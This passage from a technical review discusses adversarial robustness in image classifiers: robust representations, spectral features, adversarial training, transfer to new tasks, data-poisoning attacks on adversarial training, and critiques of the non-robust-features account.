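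Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause, because robust networks shrink the whole set of images they accept instead of just ignoring certain features. This isn't a strong objection, because using only robust features would also shrink that set. Such a network is confident only when an image contains a large, visible pattern, and these patterns vary in far fewer ways than noise does. The bug, feature and superposition accounts all predict that noise will be further from every class in a more robust network, so finding this correlation across 18 networks doesn't distinguish between them.

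To test whether the high dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds itself makes the network fragile, researchers could train a network to give low confidence on noise and slightly altered noise, without training it on attacked photographs. If the manifolds' dimension fell and robust accuracy rose, that would support Salvatore and colleagues. If the dimension fell but tiny changes to photographs still fooled the network, the high dimension would be only a symptom of the fragility.

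## How are robust representations built, and how do they help defence?

A representation is robust if no allowed change to an image moves it far. What counts as far depends on the usual distance between the representations of different images. In their 2019 reply to comments, Engstrom and colleagues therefore compared the two distances for a layer of a network:

$$R=\frac{\text{average of }\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|}{\text{average of }\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(z)\|}$$

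Here φ(x) is the layer's output for an image x, and the averages are over random images x and z. A low value means the layer is robust. In the two-coordinate data, where x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.01y, the average distance between two random inputs is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. If an attacker can move either coordinate by up to 0.02, the ratio is 0.02 for the first and 2 for the second.

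A robust representation protects any linear classifier that uses it, as long as the weights w are not too large:

$$\left|w^\top\varphi(x+\delta)-w^\top\varphi(x)\right|\le\|w\|\,\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|$$

Defenders can build a robust representation first and then fit a simple classifier to it. A representation that sends every image to the same point is perfectly robust but useless, so a good one must also vary across images.

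### Features from a graph of nearby inputs

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, build such features without labels or a neural network. They draw a graph with one node for each input and connect two inputs if the distance between them is at most T. They then give each input i a number vᵢ, keeping the numbers of connected inputs as close as possible:

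$$\min_v \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{connected}} (v_i-v_j)^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_i v_i=0,\ \ \sum_i v_i^2=1$$

The two conditions prevent every input from getting the same number. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the connections. The minimum is the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. Later eigenvectors provide further features.

Suppose n inputs form two equally large clusters. Inputs in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, inputs in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and the graph connects inputs that are at most T = 6ε apart. The graph then has two separate parts, one for each cluster, and the feature is 1/√n on one and −1/√n on the other. An attacker who moves every input by up to ε can change each distance by at most 2ε. Distances within a cluster are then still at most 6ε, and distances between clusters are still at least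 8ε, so neither the graph nor the feature changes.

Garg and colleagues also give a guarantee for less tidy data. Let λ⁻ stand for the eigenvalues of the graph with threshold T − 2ε, and λ⁺ for those with threshold T + 2ε. If an attacker turns the dataset X into X′ by moving each input by at most ε, the features F satisfy

$$\|F(X)-F(X')\|\le 2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}}$$

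This holds except that all the signs may be reversed, which makes no difference to a classifier trained on the features. Suppose each cluster has 100 inputs and one stray pair from different clusters is only 7ε apart. The lower threshold leaves the clusters unconnected, so λ₂⁻ is 0 and λ₃⁻ is 100. The higher threshold adds one connection, which raises λ₂⁺ to at most 0.02. The attacker can then move the feature vector, which has length 1, by at most 0.04. If many inputs filled the gap between the clusters, the bound could become too loose to be useful.

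To compute the feature for a new image, the method adds the image to the graph of training images and solves the problem again. Garg and colleagues prove that this works on a task where a nearest-neighbour classifier fails. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and each input's label is the sphere it lies on. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64, so a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own. A distance threshold slightly above 1.41 connects all the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated, and small changes don't alter this pattern.

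The method is more a proof of concept on real images. Garg and colleagues computed 20 features for 11,000 handwritten digits and fitted a linear classifier to them. When the changes to the images were large enough, this classifier was more accurate than a small adversarially trained network. But they made the attacked images by targeting that network, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors took too much computation. They acknowledge that an attack aimed at the spectral features might have lowered the classifier's accuracy more.

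They also proved that if any robust function of a dataset exists, their method finds one with a weaker guarantee, though the result is of little use unless the dataset is extremely large. They then compared their bound with the adversarial error of trained networks on all 45 pairs of digits. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier, which suggests that the graph captures part of what makes a pair of digits hard to classify robustly.

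### What adversarial training does to a representation

Adversarial training is the usual way to get a robust representation of photographs. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared 50-layer networks with and without it, using an ℓ2 budget of 3:

| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
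| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

"Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations" describes an experiment that adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its representation in a network matched that of a second photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to build their robustified dataset. With a standard network, the adjusted image still looked like the first photograph, so two images with nothing visible in common had nearly the same representation. With a robust network, the adjusted image came to resemble the second photograph. This also worked when the starting image was random noise, and when the second photograph showed a kind of object absent from the training data.

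Training the robust network against small changes also altered how it represents images that are far apart. For a standard network, Engstrom and colleagues could match the second photograph's representation with only small changes to the first photograph's pixels. To do the same with the robust network, they had to allow changes much larger than the training budget of 3.

The researchers also changed images to increase a single entry of the representation, repeatedly following that entry's gradient. With a standard network, this produced patterns that people could not interpret. With the robust network, it produced recognisable things, and a given entry produced the same thing whatever the starting image. The test photographs with the highest values for that entry showed it too. By stopping early, the researchers could add stripes to a photograph and leave the rest of it recognisable. So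 gradients in a robust network point towards visible changes. This makes sense if adversarial training penalises entries that respond strongly to invisible changes.

Most of this evidence consists of pictures that people judged by eye. In a 2020 review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues noted that much research relied on the idea that robust networks match human intuition, but they treated that idea as still unconfirmed.

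A robust representation doesn't need adversarial training from the first step. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with standard training and then switched to adversarial training. They report similar or better robustness, higher standard accuracy and 8–25% less training computation. With seven attack steps, an adversarial pass through the data takes about eight times as much computation as a standard one, so replacing a tenth of the adversarial passes with standard ones saves about 9%. Standard training encourages non-robust features, so it is less clear why the early phase does no harm. One possible reason is that networks learn mostly robust features early and add non-robust ones later, as Tsilivis and Kempe found. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early phase makes the representation smoother, but they assume this in their theory rather than derive it.

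### Do robust representations work on new tasks?

A network trained on ImageNet is a common starting point for tasks with fewer images. The simplest method keeps the network fixed and trains a linear classifier on its representation, while full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. More accurate ImageNet networks usually do better on new tasks, so we might expect robust networks, which are less accurate on ImageNet, to do worse.

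Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They tested both methods on 12 datasets, and some of their results were:

| New task | Fixed, standard | Fixed, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
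| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed representations, the robust networks had the higher average on each of the 12 datasets, though by less than 0.3 points on three of them. With fine-tuning, they were ahead on nine, level on one and slightly behind on two. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects.

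The comparison slightly favours robust networks, because Salman and colleagues chose the best training budget for each dataset. Some budgets were so small that the resulting network was nearly standard, so the best robust network was unlikely to do much worse than the standard one. This advantage can't explain gains of 14 and 21 points on the two CIFAR datasets.

Image resolution explains part of the pattern. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. CIFAR images have to be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across, which copies each pixel about 49 times and makes the ℓ2 distance between two images about seven times as large. A budget of 3 on the enlarged images therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the originals. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best budgets were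 similar to those for CIFAR. A robust network ignores fine detail, which lowers accuracy when the task is to tell similar birds apart but has little effect when the images have no fine detail.

They also found that accuracy and robustness each help transfer. Among networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, and the same was true of standard networks. One robust network with 66.12% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10, while a standard network with 77.32% on ImageNet reached 97.47%. Networks trained to ignore texture transferred less well than the adversarially trained ones, so ignoring texture does not fully explain the benefit of adversarial training.

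These tests measured accuracy on unmodified images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) measured robustness and found that a network's vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with the vulnerability of linear classifiers trained on its fixed representation for new tasks. We expect this from the inequality at the start of this section, since the new classifier receives the image only through the old representation.

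### Why a defence has to change the features

If a fragile pattern helps a network recognise deer, the network is not malfunctioning when it responds to that pattern. Engstrom and colleagues therefore argue in their reply that defenders have to make sure networks learn the right features, as well as fix bugs.

If this is correct, any defence that leaves the network dependent on such patterns should fail against an attacker who knows about the defence. Smoothing the input is one example. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of 10,000 weak coordinates predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy, and an attack of 0.06 reduces this to 0.13%. Replacing each pair of neighbouring coordinates with their mean doesn't change the overall average, with or without the attack, so both accuracies stay the same. A filter helps only if it removes the patterns the attacker uses, and then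 the network also loses whatever those patterns contributed to its accuracy.

Hiding gradients makes attacks harder to compute, but it doesn't change what the network responds to. An attacker can approximate the gradient, or attack another network that has learned similar features. According to Garg and colleagues, Anish Athalye and colleagues reported breaking six defences submitted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, before it took place. Athalye and colleagues blamed "obfuscated gradients" in their paper's title.

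These failures are consistent with the argument but don't distinguish it from the alternative, because a network whose weaknesses were all bugs would also stay vulnerable if its gradient were hidden. The earlier results are better evidence. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many bugs but left the features fragile, and the benefit of robustified data disappeared under larger attacks.

Adversarial training changes the features a network uses, which is the simplest explanation for its success. But a robust network can help people attack other systems, since attacks made on it tend to transfer better than attacks made on non-robust networks. *Defense That Attacks* tested this on 36 networks and recommends that evaluations of a defence also measure how well attacks made on the defended network work against other networks. This matters most for networks that anyone can download.

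### When someone alters the training images

In the fixed-target dataset from the relabelling experiments, image changes too small to notice determined what the network learned. Someone who can alter training images could therefore misdirect a network even if every label looks correct.

Several methods of this kind work well against standard training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested four earlier ones on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. Networks given standard training on the altered images classified only 9–23% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94% after training on unaltered images. Adversarial training on the same altered images still gave 77–84%, with little or no loss of robust accuracy, because a network that ignores easily flipped patterns is hard to mislead with them.

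Tao and colleagues then looked for changes that would defeat adversarial training. Instead of making the fragile patterns point to the wrong class, they made them point more strongly to the right one. Their theory uses a version of the Tsipras distribution in which the strong coordinate has mean y and each weak one has mean ηy. For a linear classifier, adversarial training with budget d acts as if each mean were d closer to zero. With η = 0.03 and alterations of 0.06, the weak coordinates come out as follows:

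| Training data | Mean of each weak coordinate | Training budget | Mean that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.03y | 0.06 | 0 |
| Shifted towards the wrong class | −0.03y | 0.06 | 0 |
| Shifted towards the right class | 0.09y | 0.06 | 0.03y |
| Shifted towards the right class | 0.09y | 0.09 | 0 |

In the third row, the strong coordinate also returns to its original mean, so adversarial training produces exactly the classifier that standard training would have found on clean data, and that classifier fails under attack. Tao and colleagues prove that the training budget must rise to ε + η, which is 0.09 here, to remove the weak coordinates.

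If training images have been altered by at most ε, training with a budget of 2ε covers every attack of size ε on the clean images, whatever the data. This is because an attacked image is within ε of the clean image, which is itself within ε of the altered version in the training set. Accuracy may still be low, because the classifier may fail to learn to resist changes as large as 2ε.

The effect on real images is substantial. For CIFAR-10, with alterations and test attacks of up to 8/255, an 18-layer network gave these results:

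| Training | Unmodified images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, budget 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Altered data, budget 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Altered data, budget 8/255, with random noise | 87.62% | 36.25% |
| Altered data, budget 8/255, with smoothing | 83.95% | 40.07% |
| Altered data, budget 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The altered data raised accuracy on unmodified images by almost six points, so a developer who checked only that number would think the data had improved. Smoothing recovered less than half of the lost robustness, while the larger budget recovered all of it. These results support the argument that a defence has to stop the network from relying on the fragile patterns. The last row doesn't show that altered data are better than clean data, because the clean comparison used the smaller budget.

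Tao and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker can alter the whole training set, but the attack is weaker when some images stay clean. When 40% were clean, accuracy under PGD was 47.0%, not far below the 50.6% for fully clean data. A larger perturbation budget in the defence lowers standard accuracy, and finding a good budget takes several training runs that need a lot of compute.

### Do robust networks see what standard ones miss?

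If non-robust features sometimes mislead a standard network on ordinary photographs, a robust network should get some of those photographs right. *Natural Jammers*, from October 2026, looked for them among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It compared standard networks with 17 robust ones and counted the unmodified images that only one of each pair classified correctly:

| Design | Training budget of the robust network | Only the robust network is right | Only the standard network is right |
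|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 1 | 4.90% | 12.34% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 4.63% | 7.61% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 1 | 4.28% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 3 | 3.61% | 16.93% |
| WideResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 4.46% | 8.29% |
| Vision transformer (B/16) | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 3.14% | 10.93% |

For the convolutional networks at a budget of 1, only the robust network was right on 4.3–5.0% of images, and only the standard one was right on 8.3–12.3%. The researchers call the images that only the robust network got right "jammed" and argue that non-robust features in them push the standard network towards the wrong answer.

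They then changed the images in several ways, using the two ResNet-50 networks with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The standard network gets every jammed image wrong by definition, but it classified 31.8% of them correctly after fine detail was filtered out. Under a stronger filter, its accuracy on the images that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%. Enlarging the centre of the picture also raised accuracy on the jammed images and lowered it on the others.

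When the researchers moved the fine detail of a jammed image onto an image that both networks got right, the standard network gave the new image the same wrong label as the jammed image in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the larger shapes around it.

Whether an image was jammed also depended on how it was cropped and on the design of the networks. After the researchers cropped 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images were no longer jammed, and 873 others became jammed. Changing the design of the networks produced a mostly different set of jammed images, with an overlap typically below 15% of either set.

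These results need to be compared with how often two standard networks disagree, which the study does not report. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured this on the same ImageNet images to find out how many new mistakes appear when a company replaces one network with another. For two standard ResNet-18 networks with error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, the first was right and the second wrong on 6.44% of images. Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights had equal accuracy but differed on 10.4% of images, or about 5.2% in each direction.

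So a second standard network corrects at least as many mistakes as a robust one does. This is partly because the robust network is less accurate overall, but adjusting for accuracy doesn't reverse the result. If the standard and robust networks made unrelated mistakes, 18.8% of images would be ones that only the robust ResNet-18 gets right. The actual figure is 4.90%, or 26% of that. For the two standard networks, the actual figure is 30% of what unrelated mistakes would give.

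Other work also finds frequent disagreement between standard networks. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that repeated training runs gave substantially different predictions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even on correctly classified images. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the average disagreement between two runs equals the test error if the confidence of the runs' combined predictions matches their accuracy. Two runs with 30% error would then disagree on about 30% of images, including some that both misclassify but label differently.

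The number of jammed images is therefore no evidence that non-robust features mislead standard networks. The filtering and cropping results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard network starts with zero accuracy on jammed images, so changing its output cannot lower its accuracy. Many of these images may be borderline. The standard ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.52 on jammed images and 0.66 on images that it alone got right, which is consistent with this explanation. A fair test would apply the same filters and crops to images that one standard network gets right and another gets wrong. If the second network's accuracy recovered just as much, non-robust features would not be needed to explain the recovery on jammed images.

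The images that only the standard network gets right are more informative, because they clearly outnumber the images that one standard network gets right and another gets wrong. Their number rises quickly with the training budget, as expected if robust networks give up useful patterns.

The study's figures also show that filtering is a poor general remedy. The filter that corrected 31.8% of the 2,140 jammed images (about 680) also caused about 4,900 new mistakes on the 33,071 images that both networks had got right, lowering accuracy on them to 85.1%.

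### Are small changes too narrow a target?

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected in 2019 that researchers were paying too much attention to tiny pixel changes. They saw non-robust features as one example of a familiar problem, in which networks learn superficial patterns that stop working when conditions change. Fog, blur or a different camera can make these patterns fail without an attacker. They pointed to networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, from images that looked plain grey to people.

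They also argued that adversarial training can make this wider problem worse. It improves resistance to noise made of fine or medium-sized patterns, but weakens resistance to changes spread smoothly over the image. In one test it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. On this account, an adversarially trained network still relies on superficial patterns, just different ones.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small-norm changes are only a small part of what networks should withstand. They said they had aimed to show that networks use patterns people can't see, and that finding more kinds of these patterns would strengthen their case.

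The objection doesn't undermine the evidence for non-robust features, but it limits what we can expect from a robust representation. The formal definition depends on a norm and a budget, and adversarial training discourages only the features that fail under changes within those limits. A smooth haze changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the training objective doesn't cover it. The training may still help, but this has to be measured case by case. The robust networks usually did better than the standard ones on the corrupted medical images described earlier, but much worse in the fog test. A hospital or car maker would therefore need to test a network under the conditions in which it will be used, regardless of its score under attack.
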